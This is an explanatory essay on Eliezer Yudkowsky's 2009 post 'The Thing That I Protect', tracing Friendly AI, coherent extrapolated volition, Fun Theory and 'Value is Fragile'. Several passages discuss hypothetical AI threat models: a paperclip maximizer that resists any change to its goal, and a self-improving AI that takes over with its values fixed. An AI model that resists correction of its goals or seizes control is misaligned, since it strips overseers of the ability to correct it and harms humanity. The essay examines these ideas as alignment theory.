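# Yudkowsky's "The Thing That I Protect": What Friendly AI Is Meant to Safeguard

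## Friendly AI and extrapolated volition before 2009

*The Thing That I Protect* is a short post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 7 February 2009. He writes that he works for a future far better than humanity's past, and that human values matter to this goal because only agents who hold them would build such a future. According to a wiki summary reposted by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Thing That I Protect*, Yudkowsky's cause is neither Friendly AI nor specifically the preservation of human values. The post still discusses both ideas throughout, and he had already spent most of a decade on them.

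Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a very powerful AI designed to have good effects on humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term to any AI that can at least make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He expected such systems to surpass human intelligence quickly and by a wide margin, so he ruled out safeguards that depend on an AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such safeguards might work for a while but would then fail completely. The capital F distinguishes the technical term from ordinary friendliness, but the LessWrong discussion *Work harder on tabooing “Friendly AI”* notes that some writers used the term for any AI that is beneficial on the whole, while others used it only for an AI with a stable and desirable utility function.

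A utility function U gives each outcome x a score, U(x). If P(x | a) is the probability that action a leads to x, an idealised agent takes whichever action maximises the expected score, Σ P(x | a) U(x). The formula doesn't limit which outcomes can score highly, so a powerful AI could pursue a goal that is worthless to humans. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, whose only goal is to make paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described such a machine, which would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and would resist any attempt to change its goal.

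An agent can resist a change to its goals without malice. If its top goal is X, it will judge a rewrite that would make it pursue Y by how much X results. An agent that wants paperclips would reject a different goal because it would then make fewer of them. Bostrom drew some comfort from the same reasoning, since a superintelligence that starts out friendly would not deliberately stop being so. He restricted the argument to agents with one clearly identified top goal, which human beings may not have. The outcome then depends on the first choice of goal. Bostrom suggested that people could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would judge outcomes if they had thought about them very long and carefully, with better memories and more intelligence. Yudkowsky developed a similar idea at length a year later, though he credits Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* with starting him on it.

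### "Something to Protect"

The title of the 2009 post refers to Yudkowsky's essay of 30 January 2008, *Something to Protect*. In it he borrowed a motif from Japanese fiction, where characters draw their power from a person they want to protect. In Western superhero comics, the hero gains power first and then looks for a use for it. Yudkowsky thinks people become good at reasoning in the Japanese order, by first having something they want to protect.

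His argument concerns how people discover that their idea of rationality is wrong. Suppose you must choose between saving 400 lives for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of saving 500 lives and a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 450 on average. Many people still feel that certainty is the rational choice, and pride in being rational gives them no reason to question the feeling. If one of the 500 is your daughter, and you do not know which, her chance of living is 80 per cent under the certain option and 90 per cent under the gamble. A parent who cares more about her than about rationality will compare the odds, and may come to understand rationality better as a result.

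Yudkowsky reports the same of himself. Believing strongly that he ought to be rational made him somewhat better than average at it, and he went further only once he had "something terribly important" to do. The general claim has thin support (one life story, a thought experiment and a quick sketch of how science beat authority). It also raises the worry that people who put a cause above rationality will drop rationality when it threatens the cause, though he insists that nobody should deliberately believe a useful falsehood. He deliberately left his own cause unnamed. When a reader pressed him in the comments, he replied that naming it would have turned a piece on rationality into propaganda.

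### From decision to volition

Yudkowsky had already given most of the answer to what Friendly AI is meant to safeguard in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which split Friendly AI into three problems. Programmers must keep a goal intact while the AI rewrites itself, choose something nice for the AI to do, and specify a goal that does not accidentally wipe out the human species. He thought the third problem was by far the hardest. For instance, an AI trained to make humans smile may end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The paper is about the second problem.

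He had put that question off in 2001. *Creating Friendly AI* covered the design of goal systems but not their content, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *Creating Friendly AI*, and in 2004 he admitted that he had "flinched away" from the content. He kept the idea that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was, but he disowned the rest. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, asked people to redirect links from the 2001 document to a newer chapter of his. In a comment under the 2009 post, he called the document obsolete and said that the 2004 paper, some blog post or a good AI textbook had replaced whatever was in it.

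The 2004 proposal starts with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B and still gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him.

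People make extrapolations of this size all the time without noticing. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what he would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education rather than a single missing fact, and he would have to settle moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Today's Fred might not recognise the man he would become. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. Although he has never seen a paperclip, he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

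Yudkowsky calls the procedure needed to get from a brain to its volition a dynamic. The name doesn't guarantee that the procedure works, since a programmer could also give it to software that simulates replacing Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves as his volition.

### The definition, clause by clause

As of May 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should begin by working out the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind. His definition, given "in poetic terms", starts with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". The example of the two boxes illustrates knowing more. To illustrate thinking faster, he imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear after another week's thought.

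The next condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts other people. An AI able to inspect Fred's mind finds that he made up this reason and simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he had less hatred, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", meaning what people are, from "humane", meaning what, being human, they wish they were. An extrapolation has to capture the humane wishes too.

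It also has to suppose that we "had grown up farther together". People influence each other's wishes, so a model of what they would want must account for those influences, including the social forces that make people nicer.

The remaining clauses govern what the AI does with the results. It acts where the extrapolation converges and leaves options open where humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made. It acts where wishes cohere, which is different from a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference in 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one in 60 per cent. The extrapolation uses only the desires people would want it to use, so Fred's hatred counts only if he would want it to. The procedure may also rewrite or replace itself if people would wish it to. Yudkowsky later put the whole proposal more plainly in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment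 target)*, saying that the AI should do what existing humans would want of it if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, and knew and governed themselves better, to whatever extent most of them would want the same things.

Yudkowsky offers three rough measures, which he calls ad hoc, of how much to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best prediction is that Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person it was extrapolated from. At short distance, Fred readily agrees once he hears the explanation. At medium distance, he needs long education and argument before the wish becomes obvious in retrospect. At long distance, he finds it incomprehensible.

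Spread, muddle and distance should all weaken a "yes" faster than they weaken a "no". Suppose there is an 80 per cent probability that our remote future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons that nobody alive can follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Yudkowsky requires far more agreement and predictability for an instruction to do one particular thing than for a veto, because the instruction steers everyone into a narrow slice of the possible futures, while the veto only closes off a narrow slice. If the results are too chaotic to read at all, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

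Extrapolating volition gives a machine licence to overrule what people say they want, and Yudkowsky saw the danger. Between humans, he would allow only short-distance extrapolation. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, their decision stands, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to serve that person's volition over their protests. He thought an AI needed different precautions, because a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous, then grants it when the person indignantly insists, still kills them.

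### A starting point, and no list of principles

Two days after writing the paper, Yudkowsky decided that he had conflated two things with different purposes, an initial dynamic and a "Nice Place to Live", and he added the correction to the text. An initial dynamic is the procedure an AI starts with for working out what people would want, and a Nice Place to Live is a world they might then choose. The one he had in mind had a few background rules that would work like laws of nature and that anyone could learn in reasonable time. They would replace present rules, such as that everybody ages and dies. He kept it out of the initial dynamic because its rules were his guesses, because they added complexity, and because programmers who build in such things may make them hard to remove.

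He gives the same answer to people who would rather have an AI serve each person's volition separately. A collective procedure can still result in everyone being left to their own wishes, but separate procedures cannot revise the rules by which they interact, so any mistake in those rules would last forever. For example, nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult, so a machine that extrapolated only what it found there might turn the child into something else entirely.

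The correction also led him to revise part of his own scheme. Rules requiring broad agreement before any change, including the preference for "no", could leave humanity stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He therefore reclassified them as features of a Nice Place to Live, to go into the initial dynamic only if they did not cause that kind of inertia. This makes the asymmetry between "no" and "yes" a more provisional part of the 2004 proposal than the definition is.

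Fear of fixing a mistake for ever also explains his hostility to what he calls Ten Commandments, meaning any short list of moral principles for programmers to install. Human psychology has hundreds of drives. Treat what people care about, for the sake of argument, as a sum:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

A list of ten principles supplies at best V₁ to V₁₀, rough copies of the first ten terms. The AI will go wrong wherever a copy differs from its original, but the bigger problem is that it would ignore U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ completely. One result might be machines that keep everyone safe but take away their liberty. Yudkowsky concedes that human minds do not really run on utility functions, and the number 245 is only illustrative. The argument holds as long as the list is much shorter than what it represents. In January 2009 he went further, arguing that losing a single part of human value could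 ruin the future.

He adds that people who propose such lists usually want to install sentences, not drives. They imagine how their commandments would affect an attentive human student, who already has the emotions that give the words their ordinary meaning, but an AI would lack those emotions. His alternative is to make the AI refer the question back to humanity. He admits that this is itself a choice by the programmers, and different starting procedures might settle into different final ones.

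### What the proposal was for

The first motive Yudkowsky lists is to "defend humans, the future of humankind, and humane nature". The humans are the six billion people then alive, with their lives and liberties. The future is trillions of lives or many more, spread over the stars. He says that the living, though far fewer, "carry the seed complexity" from which that future would grow, an idea he returned to in 2009. His list for humane nature, which does not rank fun or mischief below compassion, includes love, laughter, happiness, fun, fairness, compassion, moral argument, naughtiness, juvenile mischief and the wish to be better people.

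He also wanted room for moral growth. Within living memory, Black Americans had been made to ride in the back of the bus, and he assumed that some practice that now looks harmless would one day look as bad. An AI that locked in the morality of 2004 would therefore lock in its errors. He did not want programmers to hijack humanity's destiny, or anyone to have a motive to fight over the first AI. To test whether the proposal was fair, he asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. He would tell them not to trust their present selves and to include everyone in the extrapolation. They would have to give him the same advice, since they could not expect him to agree to extrapolate only Muslims. The argument applies only to builders who admit that they might be mistaken, and Yudkowsky says he does not know whether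 even they would find nothing to fight over.

### Doubts and replies

Yudkowsky accepts that the procedure may find nothing that humanity can be said to want, and he forbids programmers to force an answer. He hopes that humanity's wishes will cohere, partly because many quarrels rest on errors of fact or poor thinking, which the first clauses of the definition would remove. He also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, as when Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, while the goodwill of someone like Gandhi extends to everybody and so adds to the goodwill of others. Extrapolation would therefore produce coherence if it made people benevolent, but it is a further assumption that it would. For the weaker claim that most people at least wish to be better, he offers only intuition, which he labels "worthless reasoning". If a first attempt found nothing coherent, he would let programmers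 try a few other plausible definitions of "want", provided they looked only for coherence and not for an answer they liked.

A coherent answer might also be vile. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that only 20 per cent of people care about fairness, even after extrapolation, and that the other 80 per cent would let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. Christian Rovner asked him why the design did not simply guarantee certain rights. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn of an inalienable right only from the people who perceive it, so a programmer who writes in a bill of rights is imposing his own perceptions on everyone else. He added that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would add such a bill at the next step. Readers who think torture is wrong whatever anybody wants will find this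 unsatisfying, and Rovner said he still felt uncomfortable.

Another difficulty was that, to predict people well enough, an AI might have to simulate them in such detail that the simulations were themselves people. Forbidding such simulations could bias the results, above all on the question of which simulations count as sentient. Yudkowsky left this unsolved, writing, "Ask me again about this problem in a year".

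The last safeguard he considered was a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before anyone set the AI irrevocably in motion. Programmers could refuse to go ahead but could not adjust the result to their taste. Even a veto could do great harm, because any future much better than the present will contain something that horrifies people now, and a judge might reject a good one for that reason. Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from much of the America of 2000, and he thought that most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. But he also thought that running the AI without anyone checking the outcome was a serious matter. His working rule was to trust nothing until he saw that it worked better than he did, and he left the question of whether a Last Judge was necessary to a theory of Friendly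 AI that did not yet exist.

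## January 2009: what a good future contains and how easily it is lost

Under the 2004 proposal, humanity's extrapolated wishes would settle what a good future contains. But people who cannot picture such a future may not want to work for it, and Yudkowsky thought nobody would want to live in most imagined utopias. George Orwell had made the same complaint about the Christian heaven, with its gold, precious stones and endless hymns. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's entry *Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky adds that conservatives routinely use the prospect of endless boredom as a conclusive argument against extending lifespans, and occasionally against the whole Enlightenment hope of a better future. He replied in December 2008 and January 2009 with a series of posts on what would make a very good future worth living in, and called the subject Fun Theory.

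### Some laws of fun

On 26 January 2009 Yudkowsky condensed the series into *31 Laws of Fun*, a list of advice for authors and futurists. He first tells them to picture a typical day for someone who has lived in the utopia for a while. Never having to work again is wonderful news to an exhausted peasant, but may not be much fun two months later. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, people tend to imagine a single moment of good news when they should imagine an ordinary moment ten years on. They also fill their utopias with activities they think they ought to enjoy.

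Making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of life. He would remove drudgery to make room for better challenges. A reader of *High Challenge* (2008) quotes his description of the alternative, in which technological progress ends with people staring forever at a screen with the words "YOU WIN" on it.

Challenges also become less fun once there is nothing new to learn from them. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character named Peer has altered his own mind so that he loves carving table legs, and he has made 162,329 of them. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky calls the passage horrifying because the last leg taught Peer nothing that he hadn't learned from the others. Someone solving a first Rubik's Cube, by contrast, has to discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that some positions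 are impossible to reach. A second cube is less fun because the solver already has those insights.

A smarter person uses up insights faster and so might get bored sooner, but also gains problems that were out of reach before. A chimpanzee, for example, can't understand a Rubik's Cube at all. Yudkowsky guesses that the supply of enjoyable problems grows fast enough with intelligence that no one would run out in the time they would want to spend at one level. He therefore wants people to become smarter over time, but slowly enough to absorb what they have already learned.

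He admits that his evidence that the supply never runs out is weaker. The Busy Beaver function gives the longest time a simple computing machine with N internal states can run before it halts. No single program can compute it for every N, because such a program could also determine whether any given machine ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Yudkowsky takes this as a hint that larger machines keep producing behaviour that earlier insights don't cover. One commenter could not see why solving the n-th random mathematical problem was any better than making the n-th table leg. Yudkowsky had anticipated a similar objection, and said novelty was only one of the things missing from Peer's life.

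Another law is that people should live by their own strength. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while the inhabitants of many fictional utopias press buttons that do things they don't understand. Yudkowsky would ask what people could do with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they know how to build.

A powerful helper can undermine this even when it means well. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is for you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will make $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250. You seem to have earned 99.975 per cent of the money. But if the AI would have made up any shortfall, you would have ended up with $1,000,000 however little you worked. Now suppose that a second AI gives you $1,000,000 regardless of what you earn. Every dollar you earn then adds to your total. The second AI gives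 you 4,000 times as much but controls your future less. Yudkowsky concedes that a preference for less control is awkward for an AI to satisfy, because it depends on how the AI reached its decision as well as on what it did.

His solution resembles the "Nice Place to Live" of 2004, a world with better rules and no further interference. The rules should be stable so that people can predict them and plan around them, which is also why courts follow precedent. Nobody prays to gravity, because it doesn't adjust itself to individuals. Yudkowsky offers such a world as a minimum that any other form of help should match or beat.

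Yudkowsky still expected a better world to shock us, as he had in discussing the Last Judge, and now gave the example of Benjamin Franklin arriving in the twenty-first century. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), he described inventing a world to offend his own sensibilities, where people keep science secret so that others can have the pleasure of discovering it, and then starting to like it. He warned against treating shock as evidence of improvement, since most possible changes make things worse. A commenter on the laws asked how anyone could know that morality had improved since Franklin's day. Another answered that people had mostly lifted taboos that got in the way of their deeper values, but a third pointed out that those who held the taboos probably counted them among their deeper values.

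### Advice, not a specification

*Local Ordinances of Fun*, by the LessWrong writer Alicorn (2012), objects to about a dozen of the laws. Alicorn wanted to play the flute without first learning to whittle one, and thought Yudkowsky had forgotten what people can do for each other. She responded to the law that improvements should come as pleasant surprises only with a scream. She also objected to a future that shocks people, pointing out that her own house has its plumbing in the bathrooms, not on the roof, and that nobody designs houses to shock people.

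Her broader objection was that people differ. If an AI withheld something for the sake of everyone's fun, the people who wanted it would know that somebody had decided they couldn't have it. She would resent an AI that could get her out of trouble and chose not to, as she had resented busywork at school. Anyone setting permanent laws of fun for everybody would have to get them exactly right, and she doubted that she could either.

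Robert Miles replied that Alicorn had misread the law about surroundings, which only calls for a world more like the ancestral savanna than a windowless office. Alicorn wasn't sure she wanted even that, since offices usually have air conditioning. When CronoDAS told her that her dislike of surprises was unusual, AdeleneDawner replied that many people are unusual in some way, so every law might horrify somebody. Will Sawin suggested that rules could adapt to individuals without those individuals choosing them. Yudkowsky does not appear among the commenters.

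In the most important reply, Vladimir Nesov said that the laws train readers to notice what is wrong with a proposed utopia and were never rules for an AI to enforce. He said that programmers should give an AI a way to work out what the rules ought to be, and that any short list they wrote themselves would have flaws like those Alicorn had found. This resolves her worry about enforcement but not the disagreement about what is fun. Alicorn did not reject the whole subject. When another user cited her post in support of *A Free Utopia*, which rested on a rule against restricting anyone else's freedom, she repudiated it as a misunderstanding of why Fun Theory was needed.

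In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky had already said much the same as Nesov. The superintelligence he preferred would set up a world with better rules and vanish once nobody needed it. But he calls this "the thought of my mind that is merely human" and says he is barred from programming it into a Friendly AI, as he is with libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. He says whoever builds the AI should start it on coherent extrapolated volition instead.

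The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky, wasn't satisfied and compared an AI's values to love. You can love Suzy, or you can love whichever woman a panel of judges selects, but the second is still your love. In the same way, he argued, an AI that follows a procedure its builder admires is still following the builder's preference, and many people would see an attempt to give it control of the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into three equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it, even though both are acting on their own values. This is a good defence of the procedure's fairness, but it doesn't show that people who never agreed to the procedure would accept it.

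If the laws are not a specification, they are mainly useful for arguing that a good future is possible and that people can describe parts of it without making it dull. Yudkowsky doesn't show that all the parts fit together. He ends the list by leaving "the simultaneous solution of all these design requirements" as an exercise for the reader, and adds that there are certainly others, such as humour.

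### Value is fragile

Fun Theory was also meant to show how many separate things make a life worthwhile. Yudkowsky thinks that when people imagine a future without human values, they take away only something trivial, like enjoying peanut butter. They still picture minds that get bored, appreciate beauty and feel happy when they finish a task, because those traits don't seem specifically human.

*Value is Fragile* (2009), published three days after the laws, argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. Yudkowsky has no objection to a galaxy of beings who look nothing like us and pursue aims he could never understand, and he says the future will look like this if things go well. If the inheritance breaks,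 he expects something dull, such as a universe full of paperclips. Changing our values for the better requires a standard of what is better, and he says only human brains contain the one we would use.

Yudkowsky gives three examples of minds with almost all human values. One lacks only boredom, the desire not to repeat itself, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done none of these things. The third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so there is nobody to enjoy them. He was less sure of this one, because consciousness still confused him and he didn't know whether such a mind was possible.

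He concludes that human value has more than one part whose loss alone would make the future worthless, though he does not claim this of every part. Eleven days earlier, in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he had named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important, while calling any such list a fool's errand.

Yudkowsky gives no formula, but an invented example shows what sort of formula his claim needs. Suppose that the worth of a future depends on five components, each scored from 0 to 1, and that an AI's goals include only four of them. The AI has no reason to spend anything on the fifth, so let it fall to 0 while the others reach 1. If we add the scores and divide by five, the result is

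(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.8

and the future keeps four-fifths of its worth. If we multiply them, the result is

1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0

and the future is worthless. Fragility needs something like multiplication, and the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, also discusses value as a product of factors. The sum in Yudkowsky's 2004 argument would not produce it. If 245 drives counted equally, losing one of them would cost about 0.4 per cent.

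Multiplying everything goes too far, however, since Yudkowsky allows that some losses are survivable. A mixed rule is closer to his view:

worth = v₁ × v₂ × v₃ × (v₄ + v₅) / 2

If every other score is 1, losing v₄ halves the worth, while losing v₁ destroys it. The arithmetic doesn't show which components of human value behave like v₁, so Yudkowsky relies on how readers react to his examples, and not everyone reacts as he does. Hanson asked whether *In Praise of Boredom* described human boredom or just Yudkowsky's own, since many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year and want novelty mainly for status. Someone else replied that those people's lives probably vary more than they seem to, and that they would find real repetition unbearable. Another commenter saw no reason to avoid collapsing into pure pleasure once we had met our other obligations, such as preventing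 suffering.

### Would a good future arise anyway?

Boredom evolved because it was useful, but a mind can succeed without it. Every agent has to divide its effort between exploiting the best method it knows and exploring for better ones, and it can decide how much to explore by calculating the expected gain. If a paperclip maximizer has T days left, a discovery that adds d paperclips a day will produce roughly T × d extra paperclips. The maximizer should search for as long as it expects to gain more paperclips than it loses by searching. Once the remaining improvements are too small, it should stop and use its best method over and over. Humans started out wanting novelty because it helped our ancestors, but now want it for its own sake, and Yudkowsky sees no reason for most other minds to do the same.

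In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, Ian C. argued that naturally evolved beings would turn out much like us, because all of them must be vulnerable and must have evolved to protect themselves. Our supposedly provincial values may therefore be common on many planets. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He gave evolved aliens a high probability of having something like pleasure and pain, a medium probability of our kind of boredom, and a low probability of a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximizer that arose from self-improving code or careless programming, he lowered the probability of pleasure and pain to medium and of boredom to low. The objection therefore somewhat weakens a general claim about alien life, but it weakens his fears about AI much less. He gave only brief reasons for the estimates, and one commenter asked for the arguments behind them.

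One commenter accepted that an agent relentlessly pursuing a badly chosen goal would produce a dull universe, but pointed out that the agent would have to gain and keep an overwhelming advantage over all the others. If many agents compete, none of them can remake everything to suit a single goal. Another commenter thought competition would keep the environment changing, so minds would always need to learn and would still get bored. Yudkowsky did expect one agent to win. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he predicted that an AI able to improve itself would gain capability very quickly, and that by default its values would drift for a while and then become permanently fixed. This forecast about technology needs its own defence, and someone who rejects it can agree with everything he says about the three minds and still be less worried. However, competition would have to preserve the right things,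 and it could reward learning without rewarding enjoyment or sympathy.

Wei Dai sorted the values that evolution gave us into categories and argued that many of them would survive without special effort if no single AI took over. Someone replied that this misses the point, because if even one indispensable value disappears, it doesn't matter how many others remain. In effect, this objection treats values as multiplied together rather than added up, as Dai had treated them. The person who replied was not sure that any value is indispensable, and claimed only that Dai had not addressed the question.

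Another objection was that human values are mere implementation details, which a mind could reconstruct if it knew what they were for. The chess computer Deep Blue evaluated positions with a function of about 8,000 parts, but anyone who lost them could build a replacement if they knew the aim was to win at chess. Yudkowsky replied that a Deep Blue that took joy in those 8,000 parts, whether or not it won, would have no interest in a replacement that merely played good chess. Likewise, evolution may have given us love because it helped our ancestors reproduce, but we would not give up love for a more efficient means of reproduction.

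Hanson read all the arguments and still disagreed with the conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks lucky because we judge it by the values it gave us.

*Three Worlds Collide*, a novella Yudkowsky serialised over the following days partly to illustrate his views on ethics, raises a harder problem. In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, set in a future where AI never worked and so no machine has taken over, a human starship meets aliens who eat their own conscious, suffering children. The novelist Peter Watts, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, called their civilisation peaceful, scientific and "undeniably moral". A second species, the Super Happy People, wants to end suffering by altering human minds. One reader of *Three Worlds Decide (5/8)* asked why humans should care about "some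 crystalline beasts" when nobody tries to make lions eat vegetables.

The humans in the story do care, which is consistent with *Value is Fragile* because concern for a suffering child of another species is itself a human value. The aliens' civilisation is harder to explain, because it has reason, cooperation and its own ethics but inherited nothing from human morality. If it also has worth, Yudkowsky's central claim is too strong as worded. He had allowed for this possibility in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he said that we might want to be friends with aliens who had independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness. The claim is more plausible for a machine whose goals come from neither humans nor an evolutionary history like ours.

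## The post of 7 February 2009, step by step

Yudkowsky finished *Three Worlds Collide* on 6 February 2009 and published *The Thing That I Protect* the next day. The Fun Theory series had already ended. The last of the 26 entries listed in LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* is *Higher Purpose*, an essay of 23 January about what could give people a purpose once nobody needs rescuing. In it, Yudkowsky (2009) expected that they would still care about friends, family, truth and freedom. According to LessWrong Wiki's *2009 Articles Summaries*, he also told readers who want to save a life to act now, because in a good enough future there may be nobody as badly off as dozens of people they now pass in the street.

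The February post is a coda to that series, though Yudkowsky labelled it a follow-up to *Something to Protect* and *Value is Fragile*. LessWrong Wiki's *Original Sequences*, an index of his early essays, lists *Something to Protect* in two sequences but omits the February post, which answers the question that essay left open. On 9 February he published *And Say No More Of It*, announcing that Less Wrong, a community blog about to open, would at his request ban Friendly AI and related topics for its first two months.

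### Two answers he rejects

Yudkowsky begins by explaining that he left his cause unnamed a year earlier because good reasoning doesn't belong to any one cause. He would expect any aliens we met to have the same Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, even if they had worked it out while protecting values incompatible with ours.

He then asks whether his cause is Friendly AI and answers "a thousand times not anymore", which implies that it once was. The thought of the AI doesn't keep him going when the work is hard. He says he would be a strange and dangerous person to build a Friendly AI if he were motivated by the image of a perfected being greater than humankind. He doesn't explain the danger, but presumably someone in love with the machine might consider it a success regardless of what happened to everyone else. He may want to create such a being one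 day, as people want a child, but for now he is "too young to be a father".

The second candidate is the pattern of human value, the information specifying what humans care about. Yudkowsky compares it to the germline, the cells that carry an animal's genes into the next generation. A male who loses his testicles before having offspring has almost no chance of passing on his genes, however healthy he otherwise is, so males evolved to guard their testicles. An intelligent agent has a similar reason to guard the physical record of its utility function, since without that record nothing will go on pursuing the agent's goals. The record of human values existed only in human brains. Yudkowsky feared that something more powerful than humans would arise without it, because somebody built an AI badly or people altered their own minds badly.

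He adds that this single point of vulnerability is why a kick in the testicles hurts more than a blow to the head. A commenter objected that a kick in the head can also end a man's chances of reproducing and is more likely to kill him. Another, who practised taekwondo, agreed with Yudkowsky about the pain, saying that the hardest kick he had taken to the head left him groggy for an hour, while a fairly weak one to the testicles ruined his day. Whoever is right, the argument about values depends on an exception that Yudkowsky makes himself, for animals that already have children or relatives to protect. They have less to lose because copies of their genes exist elsewhere, whereas human values had no such backup.

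But he decides that the pattern is "not quite it either", because he doesn't get through hard times by thinking of people laughing or being nice to each other. Nor does he sustain himself by reflecting that humour probably exists in only a tiny fraction of evolved intelligent species, or by marvelling that sympathy lets people feel what others feel.

### A future much better than the past

Yudkowsky finds his answer by recalling a small gathering on the theme "This I Believe". He took the theme to mean beliefs that most people don't share and that affect what the believer does. Two such beliefs seemed to explain most of his unusual behaviour. One was that intelligence comes from order rather than chaos, which is why he tried to master rationality and to build AI. The other was that humanity's future can be "a WHOLE LOT better than its past".

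The second belief is that the future could be so much better that people should organise their lives around it. Few people believe this, though almost everyone would like the future to be better. The wiki summary that MinibearRex reposted says that Yudkowsky's cause is simply a future much better than the present, which expresses the common wish but leaves out the belief.

Yudkowsky explains how much better he wants the future to be partly by describing futures he rejects. In one, machines race to seize as many stars as they can, mostly ignoring their own values, and most of the leftover matter becomes paperclips. In another, which he calls bittersweet, humans fade away on Earth while inscrutable robots that have outgrown love and sympathy leave for the stars. He sees no reason to leave anyone behind or give up anything precious. He wants a future that would make people shout "WOOHOO!", and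 he hopes Fun Theory has given readers "some small reason" to think that someone could describe one without contradiction. This claim is modest, because a consistent description doesn't show that anyone can bring that future about.

He says that something to protect must be able to bring tears to your eyes, which usually requires something concrete to picture. The Laws of Fun don't bring him to tears. He is moved by the thought of children who grow up never knowing our world and can't even understand it, and by the thought of rescuing people who are now in sorrow. He is also moved by signs that humanity is trying to improve, such as a space shuttle launch or a march against a war, even when they are mostly symbolic. He adds that not everything he loves has to serve a cause. When he listens to Bach, for example, he doesn't think about how every copy of the music might be vaporised.

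Most of these images show misery ending rather than fun beginning. They still express more than a wish for suffering to stop, since an empty universe would satisfy that wish but contain no children.

### What the test can establish

What sustains someone through hard work is a sensible clue to what they care about most, so Yudkowsky's test is good evidence about him but much weaker evidence about what is ultimately valuable. A parent may draw strength from the thought of one child and still believe that a million strangers matter more.

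In *And Say No More Of It*, Yudkowsky gives a counterexample of his own. A lawyer spends an hour working in a soup kitchen, when an extra hour at the law firm would have earned enough to hire five people to work in the kitchen. Volunteering is more satisfying but feeds fewer people. Yudkowsky doesn't dismiss the satisfaction, because a lawyer who has personally helped is more likely to donate real money later. But it is a poor measure of how much good each hour does.

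He noticed the same problem among his own supporters. Someone who hands out flyers promoting rationality should be more enthusiastic if the flyers might also help a Friendly AI project. In practice, he found, the preliminary work seemed dull beside the fascinating idea of finally building the AI. In a January post, summarised on LessWrong Wiki, he had also warned that detailed pleasant scenarios can drain people's emotional energy and make their actual lives seem pale. The images in the February post mostly avoid this danger because they show a lot of present sorrow and very little of the future.

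Someone could therefore feel as Yudkowsky does and still hold that human values matter for their own sake. In the post, he says that a different thought moves him, but he doesn't argue against that position.

### Values that survive and values that matter

An example that isn't in the post makes it easier to see the difference between protecting values and protecting what they aim at. A crystal buried on the Moon holds a perfect scan of every human brain and will last ten billion years without an error, but nobody ever reads it. A paperclip maximizer has turned everything else into paperclips. Someone who only wanted to preserve the pattern of human value would have succeeded completely, but Yudkowsky would have lost everything he works for.

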